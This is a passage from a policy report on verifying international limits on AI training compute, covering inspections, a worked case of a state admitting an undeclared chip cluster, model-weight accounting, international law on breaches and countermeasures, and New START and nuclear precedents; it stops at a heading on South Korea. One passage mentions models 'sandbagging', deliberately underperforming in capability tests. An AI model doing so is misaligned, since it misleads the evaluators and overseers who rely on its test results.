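*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits from Brundage and colleagues, who did not consider the highest level feasible yet. That level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. A government could therefore send inspectors to count chips now, but it would struggle to prove that a capable host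 had not deceived them.

The host might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. The requesting party could then act on the refusal, although it still would not know what was in the building.

### How close is a working system?

Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all combine the methods above, but they start from different problems and reach different conclusions about what could be ready first.

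| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Three goals: locate chips, rule out large training runs on known chips, confirm that model evaluations are authentic | Six layers: on-chip features, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Five families of agreement, judged under pessimistic assumptions |
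| Scale | Undecided, possibly quite small clusters | Thousands of chips working for months | Small data centres as well as large ones |
| Available soonest | Chip registers and inspections, within a year | The three layers that rely on people | Confidential computing on some existing chips |
| Needs more work | Monitoring hardware beside chips, 1–3 years; secure new chips, 2–5 years | The on-chip and off-chip layers | Rules on data centre computing, verifiable after five years of serious effort |

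Harack and colleagues make four assumptions that make verification harder. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They judge that, under these conditions, states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after a few years of intense effort. Baker and colleagues address an easier problem because they leave out small-scale activity, so their six layers would not necessarily work for the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips.

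Estimates of development time vary widely. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring hardware outside the chip could take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure device that sits beside each chip, and another year to mass-produce and install it. The estimates differ partly because they are for different devices. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't yet know how much money or time it would take to install their network scheme at scale, so their shorter estimate is best read as a target for a first version.

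All three consider verification achievable with enough political will, but their contributors overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would provide. Scher is also an author of the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. No one has publicly tested a complete system against a state trying to defeat it. The 2026 work on network taps is a design for a device, and the pilot in Britain involved partners who wanted it to succeed.

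An agreement that only required reports would need less verification than these systems are meant to provide. Inspectors would have to confirm the size of each reported run and look for unreported ones, but they would not have to judge whether a model was safe. This would remove much of the work of evaluating models, but it would not make hidden clusters easier to find.

### The problem of secrets

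The more inspectors learn about a data centre, the more they may reveal to a rival. Baker and colleagues, citing the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), write that verification has historically had to avoid leaks that would seriously endanger a state's security. This concern is strong for AI because a developer's algorithms and finished models are worth stealing, and a government might use the same chips for military planning or intelligence. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main political obstacle to some agreements.

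Baker and colleagues argue that a list of chips and their locations is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips did. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

For more sensitive records, the usual proposal is to let inspectors ask narrow questions and receive only the answers. In the trusted data centre that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected side would control what left the building. The computers could examine the full training record, but the inspectors might take away only a "pass" or a "fail". Similarly, host officials could accompany inspectors, as they do on nuclear inspections, and interviewers could keep to agreed questions. Because a monitoring device could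 contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check them.

These safeguards are fairly convincing for a declared data centre, where the two sides can settle the arrangements in advance, but less so for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. To establish that a building contains no AI chips, inspectors must see much of what it does contain, and a rival might request the visit in order to look around a military base. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. This would reduce the number of disputes over access but not settle them, because a government protecting a real weapons laboratory and one hiding a cluster would both have reason to refuse entry. An agreement that treated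 every refusal as a violation would penalise both governments.

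## What remains to be verified after a party admits it did not report?

An admission establishes that a party broke its duty to report, so the other parties no longer have to prove it themselves. They still need to find out whether the party has admitted everything, when and why the failure occurred, who knew about it, and what happened to the models and research that the undeclared work produced.

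Suppose State A tells the secretariat, the agreement's standing technical body, that its register omitted a data centre with 10,000 H100s. State A says the cluster existed for a year and carried out one reportable training run, which lasted 90 days and used about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Three quarters of a year unexplained

If the chips worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as State A claims, they could have performed about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The admitted run accounts for a quarter of that. In the other 275 days, the chips could have completed about three more runs of the same size.

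There may be an innocent explanation. Technicians could have spent weeks installing and testing the chips, or the cluster could have stood idle or run models that were already trained. The calculation gives only an upper limit on what else the cluster could have done, and that limit depends on two figures State A supplied. The table shows how much capacity the 90-day run leaves unexplained if either figure is wrong.

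| Time the cluster existed | At 30% of peak | At 40% of peak | At 50% of peak | Room for further 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (182 days) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 12 months (365 days) | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| 18 months (548 days) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest, and the start date accounts for most of the difference. Moving the start date from six to 18 months ago multiplies the unexplained capacity by five, while raising the share of peak from 30 to 50 per cent increases it by only two thirds. At 40 per cent of peak, each extra month adds about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Investigators should therefore establish when the chips arrived before they argue about the share of peak.

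### Reconstructing the year

The secretariat would first need State A to preserve its records, including job logs, saved models, contracts, emails and lists of who entered the building. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. That trail is probably the best evidence of what the chips did, and the easiest to destroy. The MIRI draft gives a party five days to clarify a concern, during which State A's cluster could perform another 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An employee could delete a year of logs in an afternoon, so the secretariat should ask State A to preserve its records before waiting for an explanation.

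The secretariat might also ask State A to switch the cluster off. Baker and colleagues would reserve such pauses for extreme cases because of their economic cost, but that objection is weaker here because State A had no right to operate the cluster undeclared. Inspectors should copy the machines' working memory before the shutdown, since cutting the power erases it.

The next task is to establish when the chips arrived. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips at a known starting point and monitoring them from then on, but a hidden cluster has no such starting point. The date of manufacture is the earliest the chips could have arrived. Invoices, shipping papers, building contracts and the records of companies that supplied other data centre equipment can narrow down the date.

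Other governments can also look through their old satellite images for the site's cooling towers, which would stand out on a building of about 2,000 square metres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The first image that shows the towers would indicate roughly when the site became usable. However, the chips may have run elsewhere first, so investigators should also trace their serial numbers.

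Investigators can use electricity records to check whether the cluster stood idle. A site drawing 10 megawatts uses 21,600 megawatt-hours in 90 days and 87,600 in a year. If the bills show steady use all year, State A would have to explain what the cluster was doing on the other 275 days. If use falls sharply outside the 90 days, its account is more believable. Some large data centres have their own power plants, in which case investigators would need fuel delivery records instead.

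Investigators would then compare the electricity records with the job logs and the checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They could rerun parts of the admitted job, as they would at a declared site. They should also test whether the earliest checkpoint is already a capable model. If it is, the training began earlier than State A claims, or in another place.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could use compute accounting to prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. State A could not do this for the past year unless it had kept records that others could verify. Without those records, any gaps in its logs probably can't be filled later.

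### Who knew, and why

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would know about an undeclared cluster. Together, these employees could answer most of the secretariat's questions. Suppliers and construction workers can say when the equipment arrived, and maintenance and security staff will remember whether the machines were busy. Engineers know what they trained, and finance, procurement and legal staff know who approved the spending. Senior officials may have ordered the project or learned of it later.

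State A might say that a company deceived it, which would be a convenient explanation but could be true. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, and someone had to import them and connect the site to a power supply. Investigators would want to know who signed the permits, who received reports on the training run, and when a minister first heard of it. If a ministry had been using the finished model for months, the government could hardly claim that it didn't know about the training run.

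Interviewers should speak to people separately and early, before they can agree on a story. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by interviewers. In State A, however, a government observer might frighten a witness into silence. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might help such a witness. Polygraphs probably would not help, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although Scher thinks a weak signal could still prompt further investigation.

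### Looking for other sites

The people and companies involved in the first site are the best leads for finding a second one. If the dealer who supplied State A's 10,000 chips had bought 60,000, investigators would need to find the other 50,000. They could also ask where the builders and engineers worked next.

A general search is more practical for large sites than for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly review all of those in one country. But Pilz and Heim also estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. A cluster of that size fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features from outside.

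### Records that State A could have altered

State A held most of the evidence about its cluster before it confessed, and it may have had months to prepare. For each important fact, the secretariat should therefore look for at least one source that State A does not control.

| Evidence | Who could have altered it | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs and checkpoints | The operator | Rerunning parts of the job, interviews with engineers |
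| Purchase and delivery papers | The operator, domestic suppliers | The manufacturer's serial numbers, foreign shippers and banks |
| Electricity bills | The operator, a state-owned utility | Other countries' infrared satellite images |
| Staff lists | The operator, security services | Publication records, social media, former colleagues |

Job logs are the weakest of these. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check whether a model has forgotten particular data, describes the same problem in a scheme that relies on training logs, where the model's owner has full access to the logs and can change individual steps without retraining the model. File dates are also easy to change, so the date on a clearly genuine checkpoint may not be when the training took place.

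Independent sources provide much better evidence that chips existed than of what they computed. Harack and colleagues note that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation. A government trying to deceive the secretariat would do best to tell the truth about the building and the dates, which others can check, and lie about the jobs the chips ran. Even then, it would have to make the false logs match the electricity use, produce checkpoints that a rerun would reproduce, and rely on every engineer to keep quiet.

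### Why a model is harder to account for than nuclear material

A party that hands over a model's weights, the numerical values that its parameters take after training, can still have copies elsewhere. Plutonium is easier to account for because inspectors can weigh it, and a kilogram that has been sealed in a store or handed over cannot also be somewhere else. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Training also routinely produces many copies, because developers spread the model over different chips and save checkpoints along the way.

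State A could delete copies of the model in front of the inspectors and secretly keep another. Even if it deleted them all, it could not prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and warns that even tamper-proof logs might not be enough, since a developer might extract the weights from the hardware by other means. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) similarly notes that removing training data from one store does not establish that it is gone from backups, caches, checkpoints and other copies. Witnessed deletion would still make theft less likely, but the secretariat could not treat it as proof that State A no longer had the model.

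Taking away the cluster would not solve the problem either. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. State A could surrender all 10,000 H100s and still run a hidden copy of the model on a cluster below the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. If someone has already published the weights, hosting sites can remove the model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is no way to recall all the downloaded copies.

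State A would also keep what its engineers had learned. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers worked out about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. State A's unexplained capacity would have been enough for 94,000 experiments of that size. State A might therefore have trained no second large model in the missing nine months and still have learned enough to improve its next one considerably. A large cluster is particularly useful for this work because, as Scher explains, many ideas that succeed in small tests fail at a larger scale.

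The other parties could ask State A to share its findings. This might suit an early-warning agreement like Daley's, but under the MIRI draft it would spread the knowledge that the agreement is meant to restrict.

### What to do about the model

The other parties cannot make State A unlearn anything or prove that it has deleted anything, so they would have to find out what the model can do and watch how State A uses it. State A could place a copy of the model in a secure facility, where the secretariat would register it and test its abilities. The tests would give the other parties some of the information that a timely report would have led them to seek. The MIRI draft would need an amendment to allow this, because its article on model testing covers only models from declared training within the permitted limits.

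State A might submit a weaker model than the one it trained. To check, inspectors could rerun the last stretch of training from a stored checkpoint and see whether it produces the submitted weights. A model might also perform worse in tests than it can, which researchers call "sandbagging". Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open challenges in evaluating models.

A register of weights would help inspectors recognise exact copies, but State A could alter a copy by training it a little further. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a test of whether one model derives from another after such changes. The test is designed for diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, and it needs access to the weights of both models. It also relies on private evidence that the copier has never seen. State A would be both the developer and the copier, so the test would not work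 unless someone else held that evidence.

Barnett recommends, at a minimum, monitoring how the developer runs a dangerous model and continuing surveillance to make sure its weights do not leave. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one well-secured data centre and monitoring it closely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that signed records from the chips could help confirm that safeguards, such as those against military use, were in place. These measures apply to the copies that State A has declared. Barnett acknowledges that the weights may have left before surveillance began.

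His advice concerns models that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that would. If tests showed that State A's model was no better than those anyone can download, permanent surveillance would be hard to justify, and registration with occasional checks would probably be enough. If the model were dangerous in either way, the other parties would have more reason to insist on continuing access to State A's staff, sites and later models. Scher's list of 28 possible verification methods includes testing models for unexplained gains in ability. If State A's next declared model were much better than its reported compute would suggest, State A might have used the hidden model to build it, or its researchers might have made unusually good progress without it.

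### When an admission hides something larger

State A could have admitted to 10,000 chips at one site to hide 50,000 at another. If everything it said about the first site were true, it would look more trustworthy each time inspectors confirmed a detail. Investigating the first site would also take up time that inspectors could have spent looking for the second.

The secretariat should be suspicious if State A admits exactly what other governments had already photographed, or if it produces excellent records for the 90 days and almost none for the rest of the year. It should also be suspicious if the finished model is too capable for the run that supposedly produced it. None of these signs proves that a second site exists. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, starting with a request for clarification. The secretariat could then investigate particular sites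 or people more closely and, if necessary, use methods normally considered too intrusive, such as reading the developer's code.

The better a search is at finding hidden sites, the more it should reduce suspicion when it finds nothing. Suppose the other parties think it equally likely that State A does or does not have a second site, and that a search would have a 70 per cent chance of finding such a site. After one unsuccessful search, the probability of a second site falls from 50 per cent to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or about 23 per cent. Another unsuccessful search lowers it to about 8 per cent, but only if the two searches are independent. If both rely on the same satellite images, the second will probably miss any site that the first missed.

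### When to close the file

A secretariat can't be certain that a party has declared everything, so it needs some other basis for closing a case. Baker and colleagues describe how to escalate an investigation but give no rule for ending one. One possible rule is to compare the remaining unexplained capacity with the smallest undeclared run that the parties consider serious.

To rule out a second run above 10²⁵ FLOP, State A would have to account for about 92 per cent of the cluster's capacity over the year, or all but 29 days. This might be possible with good records. To rule out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent, or all but about three days. Few operators of a hidden site would have such complete records.

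The secretariat could assume the worst about the remainder. It would treat State A as having trained three more models until State A showed otherwise, and set the level of monitoring accordingly. Governments would then have a reason to keep good records even of projects they were hiding. But a new government whose predecessor had destroyed the files would face closer monitoring because of a gap in the records that it could not fix.

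The secretariat should also require that sources outside State A's control support the start date, that the number of chips purchased matches the number found, and that no serious lead to another site remains open. Staff from each of the groups that Baker and colleagues list should have given consistent accounts. Scher proposes that AI developers regularly submit statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. State A's engineers and officials could sign similar statements that they know of no other undeclared work. Signing a false statement would put them at risk, which might persuade one of them to speak up.

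The four questions can be settled at different times. The secretariat might establish within months who ordered the project and why, but have to monitor the model for years. It could close its investigation of past activity on the condition that it would reopen the case if a new witness, an unexplained chip purchase or a surprisingly capable model appeared. The parties would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. A 10 per cent chance of another hidden run might be tolerable in an agreement meant to give early warning, but hardly in one meant to prevent superintelligence.

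## What may the other parties lawfully do after an admitted breach?

While the secretariat investigates State A's admission, the other parties must decide how to respond. If the agreement prescribes a response, as some draft AI agreements do, those terms take precedence. General international law governs anything the agreement does not cover. The law of state responsibility determines what State A owes the other parties and how they may put pressure on it, while the law of treaties determines when they may stop performing the agreement. Neither gives them a right to inspect State A's data centres, so without an inspection clause they need State A's consent.

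### What State A owes

The usual starting point is the 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them that December, but courts and governments treat much of the text as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

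Article 2 of the International Law Commission's text provides that an omission can be a wrongful act. A state that fails to file a required declaration is therefore as responsible as one that files a false declaration. State A must end the breach if it is continuing, which here means registering the data centre and filing the missing report. It must also make full reparation for any injury and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that the failure will not happen again.

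Reparation is poorly suited to compute reporting. One form, restitution, restores the situation that existed before the breach, but State A cannot give the other parties the warning they missed. Another, compensation, covers only financial losses, and a government that learned of a model a year late would struggle to calculate its loss. The remaining form, satisfaction, may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. State A's admission could therefore count towards reparation, as long as State A acknowledges that it broke a duty and not merely that a data centre exists.

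Assurances are probably more useful to the other parties. State A could pass a law requiring cloud providers to report large customers, or open its other sites to inspectors for a few years. But the articles require only "appropriate" assurances, so State A might offer legislation when the others want inspections.

### How much an admission proves

The International Court of Justice gives particular weight to statements a state makes against its own interest. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that such statements by senior officials can amount to a form of admission. It was also willing to rely on ministers' testimony that went against their own governments' interests, but treated the rest of their evidence with great reserve.

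A party that admits to unreported compute would usually also make claims in its own defense. For example, State A might admit that it operated an undeclared cluster for a year but claim that the cluster carried out only one reportable run. The other parties can accept the admission, which is against State A's interest, without accepting the claim about the number of runs.

*Armed Activities* (2005), a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda, suggests how State A could make its account more credible. Uganda had set up a judicial inquiry into the conduct of its forces and others in the Congo. The court gave special attention to the inquiry's evidence because judges had questioned people directly involved. If State A's judges questioned the engineers under oath, the judges' findings would be stronger evidence than a statement from its foreign ministry.

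A public promise to correct the failure can also bind State A. After Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, the French president and ministers announced that the 1974 series would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases that year, the court held that these announcements bound France because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return.

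A presidential announcement that State A will register every cluster above the threshold by 1 June could meet that test. A statement that State A "intends to improve its reporting" probably would not, because the court reads such declarations narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. The other parties might also have no court where they could rely on either statement. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a compute agreement would need its own clause on disputes.

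### When a company hid the run

State A may say that a company trained the model without telling the government. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental authority, or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua*, the court did not treat the contra rebels' abuses as American acts, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a subsidy or an operating licence would not make a laboratory's training run an act of State A.

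A state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Reporting what a company did does not count as adopting it. But if a ministry learned of the run, took over the model and kept using it in secret, the other parties could argue that the state had adopted the project from that point.

Under the MIRI draft, State A breaks its own duty if the report does not arrive. The other parties would therefore often not need to establish who trained the model. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, state responsibility has no general requirement of fault or intent, so whether ignorance is a defence depends on the wording of the particular duty.

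Negotiators could instead require each party to take all reasonable steps to discover and report large runs, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence. A government that licensed clusters, checked electricity use and followed up warnings might then commit no breach even if a company deceived it. This would be fairer to an honest government, but the other parties would have to establish what its officials knew and what they should have noticed. Under the strict wording, they don't need to establish this to find a breach, and governments have a stronger reason to watch their companies. The other parties could still consider what the government knew when choosing a response.

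State A's domestic law is no excuse under either wording. A government cannot justify its failure by saying that a trade secrets act kept the company's logs from the ministry, or that parliament never passed a reporting law. The United States, for example, would have to create a federal reporting duty or risk a breach as soon as its first declaration fell due. The law of treaties makes a narrow exception for a state that joined a treaty in violation of its own rules, but a missing reporting statute would not qualify. According to Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, the violation must have been manifest and must concern a rule of fundamental importance.

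### Countermeasures

The other parties can respond to an admission with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary research exchanges, and they need no special justification for doing so. A countermeasure, by contrast, is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding a declaration that the agreement requires.

Article 49 of the text annexed to the UN General Assembly's resolution allows a wronged government to take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to comply. The government may only suspend obligations that it owes to that state and should, as far as possible, do so in a way that lets it resume them later. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. The government must normally call on the responsible state to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.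 It must end the countermeasures once the responsible state has met its obligations.

Suppose State B stops sending its chip register to State A. This is fairly easy to reverse, because State B can send the missing updates later. But in an agreement with many parties, State B also owes its register to governments that have done nothing wrong. State B could file as usual with the secretariat and ask that only State A lose access.

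Training an undeclared model in response would be much harder to defend. Under an agreement that bans large runs, State B owes compliance with the ban to every party, not just to State A. State B also couldn't fully undo the run afterwards, for the same reasons that State A can't prove it has deleted its own model.

State B could choose a countermeasure unrelated to compute, such as suspending a trade concession. Countermeasures need not mirror the breach, according to material reproduced by ILSA, a law students' association, because the wronged state may have no matching obligation to suspend or may already have performed its side of the bargain. A party with no large data centres, for example, would have little to withhold. No party may respond with force, so the articles do not support bombing an undeclared data centre.

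A full admission removes most of the legal basis for countermeasures. If State A registers the site, files the report and provides whatever reparation it owes, the other parties have no outstanding obligation to induce it to meet. They may suspect a second site, but a government that takes countermeasures on that suspicion commits a breach itself if it is wrong. General international law thus gives State A a good reason to confess fully, but also a reason to make an incomplete confession look complete.

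### Is a failure to report a material breach?

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows the other parties to suspend or leave the agreement only after a material breach, which is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Which parties may suspend or leave depends on the type of agreement.

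| Agreement | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | The other party | Suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part |
| Several parties | All the others, unanimously | Suspend or terminate it towards the violator or among everyone |
| Several parties | A party that the breach especially affects | Suspend it between itself and the violator |
| Several parties, where one material breach radically changes everyone's position | Any party except the violator | Suspend its own performance towards everyone |

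The rule in the last row was written for treaties such as disarmament agreements, where each party's restraint depends on that of all the others. A ban on large training runs would probably qualify. One rival's secret run could then release every other party from the ban. This protects those parties, but it could also end the agreement in practice.

Whether State A's omission is material depends partly on what the agreement is for. If its whole purpose is to give early warning of large runs, as in Daley's design, a party that hides one has violated the central provision. In an agreement that limits training, reports are a means of checking the limit, but the other parties can hardly rely on a limit they cannot check. Tom Moore, a former Senate arms control specialist quoted by The Washington Times (2023), argued similarly that by blocking inspections and meetings, Russia "effectively defeats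 the object and purpose" of its nuclear treaty with the United States.

There are also good arguments against treating a failure to report as grounds for termination. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the United States found Russia in non-compliance but made no finding of a material breach of the treaty's central limits. This suggests that governments can treat failures of reporting and inspection as serious without terminating a treaty over them. Lawyers also disagree about whether a minor violation of an essential provision is enough to justify termination. If it were, a party that wanted to leave could use another's clerical error as an excuse, and governments would have reason to keep such errors quiet.

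The stronger view is that deliberately concealing a large run is a material breach of an early-warning agreement, while reporting a small cluster late is not. State A's breach is probably material, given the size of its cluster and its run. A prompt and voluntary admission would not change how important the violated provision was, but it would make it harder to argue that State A had repudiated the agreement.

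Even then, the others could not normally suspend the agreement immediately. The convention requires them to give written notice with reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, to allow at least three months for objections. State A could complete another 90-day run in that time.

### How New START lost its reports

The United States and Russia tried reciprocal withholding under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (American Journal of International Law, 2023).

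New START's decline began in March 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities. Russia argued that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States denied this and said the treaty's exemption clause covered only specific problems at specific sites. In January 2023, it formally found Russia in non-compliance.

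President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending New START. The Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a material breach, partly for removing more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count without letting Russia verify their conversion. It also claimed that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a separate and very narrow ground for leaving a treaty. New START had no provision for suspension, as Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out, so Russia had to rely on general treaty law. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

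Russia acknowledged that it would no longer supply the data New START required, but denied that this was wrong. The United States kept the treaty in force on its side and responded with countermeasures, which the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as proportionate and reversible.

| Information | Russia | United States |
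|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked inspectors' visas and aircraft clearances from 1 June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
| Notifications of changes | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Missile flight data | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Declined to provide it alone |
| Launch notices under a 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

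The American measures closely followed the conditions for countermeasures. The United States notified Russia in advance, offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied, and left the limits on weapons in place. It also published its own overall totals in May 2023. But National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave the further reason that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to follow. That is closer to reciprocity than to inducing compliance, which is the only purpose the articles permit for countermeasures.

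The measures did not bring Russia back. American officials met their Russian counterparts the week before the June measures, and Moscow "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia had tied its return to American policy on Ukraine, so access to American missile data was probably too small an incentive. Nobody can know whether Russia would have returned if the United States had kept sharing its data.

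### What the missing data cost

Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so even a small increase afterward could have put it over. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024. However, it says Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and the department could not certify that Russia had complied.

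The U.S. State Department blamed this uncertainty on Russia's refusals, not on its own countermeasures. The lost declarations had given the department a baseline, and inspectors had been able to check the declared number of warheads against the actual number on up to ten missiles a year. Renewed reporting would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. Dodge, a critic of the American response, objected in *Next Steps in Arms Control* (2025) to an official's remark that there was no evidence of Russian non-compliance. She considered such assurances misleading when the United States could not monitor compliance.

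New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, without verification, but that Washington never formally replied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warned that military planners on both sides would now rely more on worst-case assumptions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but announced no arms control talks.

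Reciprocal withholding would probably do more damage to a compute agreement than it did to New START. The United States could still use satellites and other national means of monitoring to see whether Russia had greatly expanded its arsenal, but these reveal little about what a data centre computes. New START also had limits that both sides said they would respect after the reporting stopped. If a compute agreement required only reports, neither side would still be observing any of its terms once both stopped reporting.

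The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the most urgent alerts in a separate agreement. Both governments continued to send missile launch notices in 2023 because the 1988 agreement required them, and neither government had suspended it. State B could keep filing its other declarations under seal with the secretariat, which would release them to State A once State A complied. Until then, State A would not see the reports, but State B would still have a complete record that inspectors could check later.

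## What happened when states admitted undeclared nuclear, chemical or biological work?

The law gives the other parties considerable freedom in responding to an admission, and past arms control cases show how governments have used it. Since the late 1980s, several states have admitted weapons programmes, or experiments useful for weapons, that they had hidden from inspectors or treaty partners. South Korea received little more than criticism, while Iran's case led to years of UN sanctions and is still open in late 2026.

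Inspectors could usually confirm what a cooperative state showed them, but found it much harder to establish how much the state had produced in the past and whether it was still hiding something. In Libya and Syria, inspectors learned of further chemical weapons only after the governments fell.

### How nuclear safeguards deal with an omission

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If IAEA inspectors find an omission, they report it to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member countries decide whether the omission amounts to non-compliance. If they decide it does, the Board reports the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that this report is compulsory,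 because the IAEA's Statute uses the word "shall". The Security Council can then order the state to cooperate, impose sanctions or do nothing.

The Board has more freedom than this procedure suggests, because the Statute does not define non-compliance. To keep a case away from the Security Council, the Board can decline to make the finding. It can also make the finding but delay the report, or send the report "for information" to signal that it is not asking for sanctions. In 2015, Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* examined cases including Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria and found that none had followed the Statute's process. It concluded that skilful diplomacy works better than a rigid formula.

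After a revolution overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, Romania's new government invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection. It disclosed that Ceaușescu's government had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. In 1992 the IAEA Board found Romania in non-compliance and reported this to the Security Council for information, and the Council took no action.

Libya had hidden a far larger programme. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. The country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Inspections over the following year confirmed that it had secretly worked on converting and enriching uranium for many years, according to *Introductory Statement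 by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*.

The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, less than three months after the announcement. However, it praised Libya's cooperation and again reported the case only for information, without seeking punishment. The IAEA moved Libya to routine inspections in 2008.

### What South Korea admitted

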